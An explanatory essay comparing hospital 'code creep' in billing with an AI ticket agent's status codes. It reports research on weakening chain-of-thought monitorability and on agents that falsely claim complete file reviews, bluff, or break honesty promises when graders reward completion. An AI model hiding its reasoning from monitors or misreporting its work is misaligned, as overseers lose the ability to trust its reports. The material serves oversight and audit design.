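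No written account can include every detail of a model's computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore requires only that a monitor can identify the key factors behind an answer. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) The paper reports monitoring failures even on problems the model could not have solved without writing out its reasoning. This weakens the common reassurance that a hard enough task will force a model to reveal how it reached its answer. The model may need to write out some steps and still omit the factor an overseer cares about.

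### Why the advantage may shrink

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described monitoring written reasoning as a promising but fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and asked developers to consider how their design and training decisions would affect it. By December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make this reasoning monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

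Models can now do more reasoning without writing anything down. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve with no written working and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, earlier models could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers had already remarked that Astra reasons less in visible text.

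This trend seems to follow from ordinary progress. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models do better without written reasoning when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that this ability correlates strongly with text prediction, and calls on all the leading developers to publish their figures. Developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction to avoid the problem, since it is one of their main goals.

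A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when it is free to do so. A mathematics problem that takes a student 40 minutes is also small compared with an agent's task with hundreds of tool calls. Models may continue to write useful reasoning during long tasks, though the part of each step that they can do silently is growing.

Another concern is how far models can control what their reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI found that they were surprisingly bad at this, and that their control declined with further training after the initial stage and with longer thinking, which it took as good news for monitoring. The November study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues is less reassuring. It found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase control. AISI also found more control in recent models,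 but only when it explicitly told them to exercise it, and they still struggled to sustain it over very long reasoning. Its report doesn't give figures on how often models control their reasoning in ordinary use.

Jeffrey Wang and colleagues describe silent problem-solving and control over reasoning as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Neither directly measures how often a monitor would miss something important. The researchers still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

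The rewards used in training can also damage monitorability. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies one cause, a reward that doesn't match what the developers intended. It lists others from earlier research, including training under pressure from a monitor and accidentally letting the reasoning influence a model's grade. An organisation that asks its ticket agent to explain each code should therefore be careful about scoring those explanations in training, because the agent could learn to write whatever scores well.

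The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, measured by mutual information. The method uses no monitor or labelled examples of bad behaviour, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. It is still unknown whether the method would work as well on the largest commercial models.

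If written reasoning does become less informative, codes that software can check against the environment, such as CHECK_DISABLED, will lose little of their value, but codes that depend on the agent's judgement could lose more. An overseer who doubts a LOW_CONFIDENCE code, or the reason an agent gives for BLOCKED, can now look for support in the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning were less informative, the overseer would have to rely more on repeating the work or on test tickets whose true state is known.

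## Telling code creep from real change

In 1981, two years before Medicare began paying hospitals by DRG, the physician Donald Simborg warned of "DRG creep", a deliberate and systematic shift in the cases a hospital reports in order to raise its payments. Doctors can often word or order a patient's diagnoses in more than one acceptable way, and payment by DRG would make some of those ways worth more than others.

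Simborg's definition requires intent, which nobody can determine from a set of claims. Code creep in the broader sense also includes unintended shifts. A supervisor who sees the share of DONE codes rise has the same problem Medicare had, because the agent may be finishing more of its tickets or only marking more of them as finished.

### The case-mix index in the 1980s

The case-mix index is the average payment weight of a group of patients. A hospital with 60 stays at a weight of 1.0 and 40 at 1.5 has an index of 1.2. If the number of stays doesn't change, a 1% rise in the index raises Medicare's payments by about 1%, whether the patients are sicker or the coding has changed.

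Between 1981 and 1984 the national case mix index rose by 8.4%, and Medicare paid more per patient than it had projected. Carter and Ginsburg (1985), in *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared Medicare bills from before and after the change in payment and used hospitals' discharge records. Changes in medical practice explained 2.1 percentage points of the rise, and the ageing of Medicare's patients explained none. Carter and Ginsburg attributed the remaining 6.2 points, after rounding, to changes in documentation and coding.

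An estimate reached by subtraction depends on measuring everything else correctly. If patients had become sicker in ways the data didn't capture, the 6.2 points would include that increase. Carter and Ginsburg also couldn't tell whether hospitals had adjusted once to the new system or would keep pushing the index up.

Re-coding patient records separates code creep from real change more directly. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index is DRG Creep?*, used a re-coded, nationally representative sample of 7,887 Medicare charts to explain the rise in the index between 1986 and 1987. About two thirds of the rise was real. Most of the rest came from more complete coding, and some from changes to the Grouper software. They concluded that most of the extra $1 billion hospitals had received was justified because their patients were more complex.

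In *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (Carter, Newhouse and Relles, 1991), the same researchers studied the following year, when the index rose by about 3.3% and added $1.5 billion to payments. They compared hospitals' coding with a consistent standard and found that only half of the rise was real. Hospitals had changed how they coded, so the adjustment had not ended by 1984.

The share of the rise that came from something other than real change was therefore about three quarters, then a third, then a half. These figures are weak evidence of a trend, since the first covers three years and comes from a different method. Re-coding can also miss part of the creep. A re-coder takes the doctor's notes as given, so if doctors start recording mild kidney problems they used to leave out, the re-coder will find those problems only in the newer charts and count the later patients as sicker. Carter and Ginsburg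 had grouped documentation with coding. A new version of the ticket agent may likewise just describe its work more fully, and reading its tool results guards against this.

### Why fuller coding is not fraud

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with heart failure every year, and 40 of them have a complication that raises the payment weight from 1.0 to 1.5. In the first year the hospital codes only 20 of the 40 complications, which gives an index of 1.10. In the second year the index could reach 1.20 in two different ways.

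| | Real complications coded | False complications coded | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Second year, fuller coding | 40 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Second year, upcoding | 20 | 20 | 1.20 |

The index rises by 9% in both cases though the patients are no sicker, so both are code creep. With fuller coding, every code is true, and the second year's codes describe the patients better than the first year's. With upcoding, half of the codes for complications have no support in the charts. Even so, it isn't fraud unless someone knew the codes were false or didn't care whether they were.

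A payer can still be justified in adjusting payments when hospitals honestly code more complications. Payment weights reflect average costs under the old coding habits, when patients with uncoded complications counted as ordinary cases and raised that group's average cost. Once hospitals code those complications, the payer pays the higher weight for these patients, while the ordinary weight still includes some of their costs. The payer overpays until it recalculates the weights.

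### A rise in DONE codes

Suppose the ticket agent closes another 16,000 tickets in the next quarter, and the number coded DONE rises from 12,000 (75%) to 13,440 (84%). The supervisor has a random sample from each quarter re-coded from the full record, using the original rules. Each sample has to include tickets with any code, not only DONE, because creep moves tickets from one code to another. After re-coding, DONE makes up 75% of the first quarter's sample and 78% of the second's.

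real change = 78 − 75 = 3 points

code creep = (84 − 75) − (78 − 75) = 6 points

Six points is 960 tickets. The reported shares have no sampling error because they count every ticket, but the re-coded shares are estimates. If n tickets are re-coded in each quarter, the 95% margin of error on the creep is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n + 0.78 × 0.22 / n)

With 200 tickets per quarter, the margin is ±8.3 points. The true creep could be anywhere from −2.3 to 14.3 points, so the supervisor couldn't rule out zero creep. With 1,600 tickets, the margin is ±2.9 points, which puts the creep between 3.1 and 8.9. But at ten minutes a ticket, re-coding 1,600 tickets takes 267 hours a quarter, compared with 33 hours for 200.

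The supervisor can get more from the small sample by comparing the old and new codes ticket by ticket, because tickets that receive the same code both times, as most do, add nothing to the uncertainty about the difference. Suppose the two sets of codes differ only on the 6% of second-quarter tickets that the agent wrongly coded DONE. With 200 tickets per quarter, the margin then falls to about ±3.3 points. If stray disagreements also affect 2% of tickets in each direction in both quarters, the margin is about ±5.1 points, which is still small enough to conclude that some creep has occurred. The comparison has to wait until the re-coding is finished so that the re-coding stays blind.

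The size of the creep doesn't reveal whether the agent's codes have become worse. Here are two agents with the same reported rise.

| | DONE as reported | DONE after re-coding | Reported minus re-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates completion | 75%, then 84% | 75%, then 78% | 0, then +6 |
| Stops understating it | 75%, then 84% | 81%, then 84% | −6, then 0 |

Both agents show three points of real change and six of creep. The agent in the lower row used to withhold DONE from some finished tickets, much as GPT-6 Astra withheld COMPLETED until a customer confirmed the fix. A new version of the agent no longer does this, so its later codes are more accurate. A supervisor who calculated only the change between quarters would treat the two agents alike, even though only the agent in the upper row needs correcting.

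Matching totals can hide errors that cancel out, so someone should also read the tickets on which the codes disagree. In a sample of 200 tickets from the second quarter, the agent that overstates completion would produce about 12 such disagreements. If most of them involve tests that failed to start, the supervisor has probably found a gap in the rule for DONE.

Re-coders' standards can change too. If one person re-codes the first quarter in April and another re-codes the second in July, a difference between the two people will look like a difference between the quarters. Re-coding both samples together, in random order and with the dates hidden, avoids this. When a language model does the re-coding, its version and prompt should be the same for both quarters.

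Agent developers can also run a test that would be hard for hospitals. They can give the saved records of finished tickets to the old and new versions of the agent and have each version assign codes. Because the tickets are identical, any difference beyond chance variation between runs must come from how the two versions code. The test can show within an hour or so whether an upgrade caused the shift, though it doesn't establish which version is right.

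### Bill inflation and the cost of coding

Economists can use Medicare's payment rules to study why coding changes. Medicare revises the DRG weights every year. When the gap widens between the weights for the same kind of stay with and without complications, hospitals have more to gain from coding a stay as complicated, even though their patients haven't changed.

Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, distinguish two explanations for a rise in higher-paying codes. One is bill inflation, in which hospitals report diagnoses that a sufficiently thorough audit would reverse. The other is costly coding, in which the diagnoses are real but hospitals leave some out unless the payment justifies the effort of documenting them or better tools reduce that effort. They cite Silverman and Skinner (2004) and Dafny (2005), who used changes in payment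 to study hospitals' coding, as evidence of bill inflation, and other studies in support of costly coding.

Under either explanation, a hospital would use the higher-paying codes more when the payment for them rises. Gowrisankaran and colleagues therefore used every Medicare inpatient claim from 2005 to 2009 to look for situations in which the two explanations predict different results. Medicare tightened its rules in late 2007. Before then, a chronic illness was often enough to qualify a stay for the higher-paying DRG. Afterwards, the hospital usually had to document an acute illness or an acute episode of a chronic one. Of the patients admitted in 2006, 77.7% met the old criteria and only 40.3% would have met the new ones.

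Before the reform, hospitals responded weakly to the size of the payment gap. Widening the gap by one full unit of weight, worth about $3,000 to $7,500 depending on the hospital, raised the share of higher-paying codes by 0.6 percentage points. After the reform, the gap had no significant effect.

Electronic medical records make detailed documentation easier. After the reform, the share of more expensive codes rose by 1.64 percentage points at hospitals with these records relative to hospitals without them. The whole increase came from patients who had not had surgery, for whom the share rose by 2.21 points. For surgical patients, it fell by 2.03 points. Surgeons use these systems less than other doctors do, so one would expect this pattern if the records made coding easier for doctors who used them heavily.

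That increase could still have come from hospitals using better software to inflate their bills. The most telling test involves conditions that patients acquire in hospital and that good care should prevent, such as urinary infections from catheters. In late 2008 Medicare began to penalise hospitals for these conditions. A hospital that used its electronic records to inflate bills would have had reason to report fewer of them. Yet hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more, and lost money as a result, because they were better at documenting whether a condition was present on admission.

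This is good evidence that the cost of coding mattered more than code inflation in the average hospital of the time. It doesn't clear every hospital, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues note that courts have found a number of them guilty of fraudulent billing. A hospital could also report its infections honestly and still exaggerate the diagnoses that raise its payments. Accurate codes can be expensive too. If every hospital had coded as the early adopters of electronic records did, Medicare would have paid an extra $1.04 billion a year, which the designers of the reform had not allowed for.

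The rise continued after those years. Daniel Crespin and other researchers at RAND examined hospital stays for 239 conditions in five states, as reported in Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue?* Between 2011 and 2019, the number of discharges coded at the highest level of severity rose by 41%. The researchers estimated that it would have risen by 13% if coding habits had stayed the same, given changes in the hospitals and in patients' age, other characteristics, existing illnesses and length of stay. Those changes leave 28 percentage points of the rise unexplained. The change from 2011 coding practices was associated with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private insurers and $4.6 billion from Medicare.

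Like RAND's estimate for 1981 to 1984, this one is a remainder, so it would include any worsening in patients' health that the adjustments missed. It could also be too low. The researchers used hospitals' discharge data, and if those data also recorded existing illnesses more fully over the eight years, the adjustment would count some of the creep as sicker patients. The researchers call the unexplained part upcoding but don't separate false codes from more complete ones, which they say requires further work.

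### Private insurers in Medicare

Private insurers also gain from recording more diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare they run. If similar people appear sicker on paper after moving from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the plan's coding is a likely cause. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite Geruso and Layton's study of coding in these plans as evidence that providers document diagnoses more thoroughly when they have a financial reason to.

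According to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reported in 2025 that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. The association has an interest in pointing to insurers' coding while insurers are criticising its members' coding.

Some of the difference between private plans and traditional Medicare could be fuller coding, since doctors with no financial reason to record a diagnosis will leave some out. But the extra money would still be an overpayment, because Medicare estimates what each diagnosis costs from patients in traditional Medicare, whose records have those omissions. A private plan that records the omitted illnesses is paid more for a member than traditional Medicare would have expected to spend on the same person, even when every diagnosis is correct.

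### AI coding tools

Hospitals have begun to use AI at two points in this process. Ambient listening tools turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into a structured note, which tends to be longer and more specific than the doctor would have typed. Coding tools then search the notes, laboratory results and problem lists for further billable diagnoses. If the cost of coding held hospitals back in 2008, software that does the work in seconds should produce a large rise in accurate codes, but it could also make doubtful codes just as easy to add.

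In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a rise using Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers' claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where coding changed most, the share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals. This contrast is weak evidence about the cause, because the first group was chosen for its steep rise.

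They then compared one diagnosis with its treatment. Heavy bleeding after childbirth can leave a woman anaemic, and serious cases often need a blood transfusion, which appears on the claim separately from the diagnosis. They split hospitals by whether the share of maternity stays coded with this anaemia had grown by more than 30%.

| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
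| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia coded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia coded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Anaemia coding tripled in the fast-growing hospitals, rising 8.3 points, while transfusions rose 0.4 points. A sudden increase in severe bleeding would not easily explain that difference.

The 2022 figures complicate the insurers' case. That year, the fast-growing hospitals coded anaemia only half as often as the others but gave nearly as many transfusions. They recorded 20 transfusions for every 100 anaemia codes, compared with about 14 at the other hospitals. Most likely, they had been coding severe cases but not milder ones. Catching up with the others would have raised their coding rate to about 8%, which accounts for roughly half of the rise. By 2025 the rate had reached 12.3%, with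 about 10 transfusions for every 100 codes. The further increase could be mild anaemia that the other hospitals still don't code, or anaemia that the patients didn't have.

At a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in the country, anaemia codes rose from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. An insurer audited maternity charts there with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria for anaemia. If the audited cases were typical of those coded in 2024, fewer than 4.7% of the system's maternity patients had the condition. This is the study's strongest evidence of upcoding because it compares codes with charts. But it comes from a single system that the insurer picked for its extreme figures. The study doesn't give the number of charts, and the auditor worked with a company that stood to gain from finding errors.

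The insurers' cost estimates are less secure than the anaemia figures. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding. They compared actual spending with what it would have been if the proportion of complex stays had remained at its 2022–23 level. As they describe it, this method removes the effect of price changes but not of sicker patients. In the ticket example, it would count all nine points of the rise in DONE as creep instead of six. BCBSA estimated that about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending nationwide might be tied to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding.

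In September 2026 BCBSA published a further estimate of $942 million in added costs for its own member plans between 2023 and 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), about $650 million of this came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying categories. BCBSA noted that a single laboratory value can suggest such a diagnosis, which makes it easy for software to find. The analysis again looked at anaemia, this time after major bowel surgery, and again found more diagnoses without a matching rise in transfusions.

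### What hospitals and insurers dispute

The AHA replied that the September analysis lacked the context needed to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending, and that patients today are older and have more complex illnesses. Its fact sheet, published a month before the estimate, gives a plausible reason for the greater complexity. As simpler treatment moves to outpatient clinics, the patients who remain in hospital are sicker on average, even if nobody's health has changed.

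As evidence, the fact sheet cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But the index is an average of payment weights, which depend on the codes, so it would have risen if patients were sicker or if hospitals had coded the same patients more fully or less honestly. The AHA's estimate that sicker patients account for 19% of the growth in hospitals' expenses over those years would be better evidence if it were based on measures such as nursing hours, which don't depend on diagnosis codes.

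LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies selling the tools say the tools correct years of under-documentation. The research firm Trilliant Health studied six large hospitals and health systems that had announced their use of AI note-taking, and found that their outpatient visits shifted towards higher-paying codes between 2018 and 2024. Trilliant also suggests that doctors had previously coded too low, partly for fear of prosecution. *Payer study* (2026), from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, also reports Trilliant's argument against fraud, which is that unrelated health systems would have had to conspire to produce the same shift. That may be a fair point about fraud, but code creep doesn't require a conspiracy, because hospitals that face the same payment rules and buy similar software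 could all drift in the same direction independently. Some of the added codes could also be wrong without anyone having intended it.

The largest gap in the insurers' evidence is that they didn't observe which hospitals used the tools. Wennberg and colleagues infer a link because coding rose as AI spread, and they list announcements by vendors and hospital systems, but they don't compare hospitals with and without the tools. DHInsights also calls the connection suggestive but not definitive. In surveys from 2024, nearly a third of American hospitals reported using generative AI, and 45% of the 43 non-profit hospitals or systems that answered a more detailed survey were testing or using autonomous coding. Tool use was therefore common enough to have affected the national figures, but a hospital whose coding rose quickly might equally have hired more coders or trained its doctors to write fuller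 notes.

Luke Chalker, who leads data science at BCBSA, told CNBC that several factors contribute to more intensive coding and that AI tools play a role. Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, put more emphasis on the technology, accepting that some of the coding might be correct but saying that technology-enabled upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more for*). Hashmi asked why two similar hospitals treating similar patients would diverge. The anaemia figures for 2022 suggest that past under-coding is part of the answer.

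Insurers and hospitals both have money at stake. Insurers pay the hospitals' bills, and the AHA accuses some of them of automatically cutting payments without reading the medical record. It also says many of the same companies describe their members as unusually sick when their own payments depend on it. Hospitals earn more from every complication that moves a stay into a higher group. One vendor advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent on its coding software, which would attract a hospital whether or not the added codes were true.

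Researchers outside the dispute mostly think both explanations are partly right. Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, thinks the truth probably lies between more complex care and higher spending for the same care. Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the diagnoses are legitimate and had gone unrecorded, but that some raise the payment without changing the patient's care. These diagnoses don't fully fit either side's account, because an auditor who asked only whether the patient had the condition would approve them, yet an insurer would still be paying more for the same treatment. Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency that administers Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term before it saves money (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

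A better study would record when each hospital switched on its tool and compare the change in its coding with the change over the same period at hospitals still waiting for theirs. This would show how much the tools changed the codes. Blinded reviewers would also re-code charts from both groups, from before and after the switch, to show how many of the new codes were correct.

### Comparing codes with what happened next

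Transfusions are a useful check on coded diagnoses of anaemia because a transfusion uses blood and staff time, while adding the code takes a few keystrokes. An analyst can also compare the two across millions of claims without reading patient charts.

The check is only as reliable as the link between the condition and the treatment. Shawn Stack of HFMA objects that doctors often manage anaemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation, so the absence of a transfusion doesn't invalidate the diagnosis. This is true of any single patient but is a weaker objection to the trend, since a real tripling of anaemia should have raised transfusions by more than 0.4 points unless nearly all the new cases were mild. If they were mild, the diagnosis may have been correct, but a higher payment is harder to justify. Adding iron treatment to the comparison would help settle this, though some of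 it may never appear on a hospital claim.

A payer that relied on treatment as proof of a diagnosis could also lead hospitals to change the treatment. Gowrisankaran and colleagues allow that hospitals may perform extra tests and procedures to document secondary conditions better.

For the ticket agent, the nearest equivalent to a transfusion is what users do after a ticket closes. Suppose that within a month users reopen 2% of the tickets the agent correctly coded DONE and 30% of those it coded DONE by mistake. If all 12,000 DONE codes in the first quarter were correct, users would reopen 240 tickets. In the second quarter they would reopen about 250 of the 12,480 that were finished and 288 of the 960 that were not, or 538 in all, and the reopening rate would double from 2% to 4%. If the agent had instead only stopped understating its work, all 13,440 DONE codes in the second quarter would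 be correct and the rate would stay at 2%.

The reopening rate would cover every ticket without the supervisor having to re-code any, but it would arrive a month late and miss faults that users rarely notice. A disabled test may cause no trouble until a later change breaks the software, and by then nobody may connect the failure with the ticket. A steady reopening rate is therefore fair evidence that requesters are getting what they asked for, but it doesn't reliably show that the agent has left the tests alone.

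## Rewards, penalties and audits

Reopened tickets and re-coded samples can reveal that an agent's codes have drifted, but only after the fact. Whether the agent has a reason to report falsely depends on the reward for each code and how often someone checks it.

Suppose that in training the ticket agent earns 1 for a ticket coded DONE and 0.2 for one coded BLOCKED. It reaches a ticket that it lacks permission to finish. If it reports BLOCKED, it earns 0.2 for certain. If it reports DONE, a check catches the false code with probability q, in which case the agent loses the reward and also pays a penalty k. On average, the false code earns

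(1 − q) × 1 − q × k = 1 − q(1 + k)

This is more than 0.2 when

q < 0.8 / (1 + k)

If an agent caught giving a false code only loses the reward, it still does better by giving one unless checks catch at least 80% of such codes. Adding a penalty of 1 lowers that threshold to 40%, and a penalty of 7 lowers it to 10%.

The probability of being caught, q, is lower than the share of tickets audited, because auditors miss some false codes. If a supervisor audits 5% of DONE tickets and the auditor spots 70% of the false codes among them, q is 0.035 and the penalty would have to be about 22. During training, developers can avoid such large penalties by checking every run against a true state they set up themselves.

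In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) generalize this calculation for people who claim benefits or loans. A false report earns its payment minus the audit probability times the penalty, and each type of report can have its own audit rate. The penalty can include repayment, as when Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll and a fee of up to $100. In their model, people misreport only to get a higher payment, so the auditor doesn't need to check the lowest-paid reports. For the ticket agent, most of the audit time would go to DONE reports.

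### Whether models follow the payoffs

The calculation assumes that an agent ends up doing whatever earns more. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this by training small models under different payoffs. In one task, a model had to judge whether a Python function was correct. The answer CORRECT earned a reward b with no check. The answer BUGGY earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. On a faulty function, CORRECT was therefore a bluff that always paid, while an honest attempt paid only as often as the model found a working example. If p is that success rate before training, honesty pays better when

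p × r / b > 1

For the ticket agent, by contrast, the honest code is safe and the false code is the gamble, but the comparison of average rewards is the same.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, meaning the model ended up giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Runs with ratios well below 1 usually did. Runs just below 1 could recover if training improved the model's success rate quickly enough. To confirm this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate the model started with. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs ended at least 60% honest. The lottery gave the models no reason to get better at finding examples, so the average reward for honest attempts never rose.

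Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct after training, down from 80% and 74% before. Raising the reward for BLOCKED to 0.6 would halve the catch rate needed to deter a false DONE, but it might teach the ticket agent to give up on tickets it could finish.

Larger models also respond to payoffs, at least when told what the payoffs are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, told five commercial models what each kind of report would earn. The models almost always switched between hiding information and reporting it truthfully, depending on the audit rule.

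A penalty in deployment may have less effect, because the model may not connect the penalty with what it did. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that a model acting as a merchant may never attribute a lost sale to its own fabrication. A note reminding the merchant to watch its reputation and sales made it honest only while its score was falling. Adding a memory made that honesty stable in the merchants that had fabricated most. A supervisor who only records a penalty against the ticket agent therefore shouldn't expect the agent to change. The record matters if developers use it in later training or to choose which version of the agent to keep.

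### Reviews that skipped files

Overstated reports are common even when nobody has told the agent about rewards. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within each model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Software then identified which files the agent had opened from its tool calls. The test was lenient, because a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file.

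In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. These 774 incomplete reviews ended in three ways.

| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds misleading. Their combined share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The balance between the two kinds also varied. Grok 4.6 made explicit false claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%. A code list with COMPLETE and PARTIAL would force models to state whether a review was complete, but they might then falsely choose COMPLETE in some of the cases where they now leave the gap unmentioned.

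The false claims also hid faults that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these faults, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished.

Agents completed their reviews more often when they had to delegate some of the reading to other agents. Those that still left reviews incomplete were no more honest in their reports, and misleading reports became more frequent among the Claude models. The exact rates may not carry over to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the five scenarios to be demanding and found that simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

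### Ignorance, habit and gaming

An agent that calls a partial review complete may have lost track of what it read, may report success after every job out of habit, or may have learned to report whatever it expects a grader to reward. A list of unopened files would help an agent that loses track, and training on impossible tasks might break the habit of reporting success. An agent that games its grader will continue until the grader can see what the agent did.

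Honest mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the false claims. An agent that has opened 48 of 50 files might believe it has opened them all, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

For more direct evidence, Bottman and Oblomkov examined their models' internal activations. Before training the models, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to tell true from false statements in a logic task. They then applied the same probe to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given one true and one false statement, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. These models gave false verdicts while still representing the truth internally, although the study covered only a single small model family and one kind of puzzle.

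Habit and gaming are harder to separate. Smyth and colleagues suggest both as explanations but test neither. Graders may have preferred convincing summaries to honest admissions. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from reporting it. Both explanations would produce the same false reports, so counting more of them won't show which is right. Researchers would have to change what the agent believes will be rewarded and check whether its behaviour changes.

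In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training. They trained copies of each version on artificial documents. In one set, graders rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

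| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders rewarded completion | Broke it when graders rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed graders wanted, since a fixed habit would have produced similar rates in both columns. This dependence had grown during training. That is good evidence of learned gaming, but these versions had no safety training, and OpenAI never released them in that form. The result doesn't establish why the agents in Smyth and colleagues' study made false claims.

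A supervisor can run a rough version of this test by giving the ticket agent the same impossible tickets twice, telling it once that an auditor will check every DONE code and once that nobody will. If the agent gives fewer false DONE codes when told about the auditor, it is responding to incentives. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test or not believe it, as Højmark and colleagues warn.

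Chance can also strongly affect how often a model admits failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. Ten admitted failure more often than the starting model and ten less often, so the reward did not consistently raise or lower the rate. In another test, changes that affected only the rounding of calculations made the rate vary between 18.6% and 84.8%.

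The researchers found the same instability in a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", when training left its use open. When training tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models ended up following the rule perfectly. So if developers reward only finished tickets, the agent's use of BLOCKED may change greatly from one version to the next without anyone intending it. Developers would need to measure it after each retraining, even if the agent finishes as many tickets as before.

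### Training a model to confess

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced o3's false claims about its own actions by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. They might have done worse without such training, but it didn't solve the problem for long file reviews.

In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, after each answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests "Confessions" to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow and assesses whether it followed them. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

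OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line. Unlike someone who calls a real tip line, the model can earn a reward for reporting itself and still keep what it gained by misbehaving. In the ticket example, an agent that falsely coded a ticket DONE would keep its reward of 1 and earn a further reward for admitting it. If developers took back the 1 and applied the penalty k whenever the agent confessed, it would again have a reason to stay silent.

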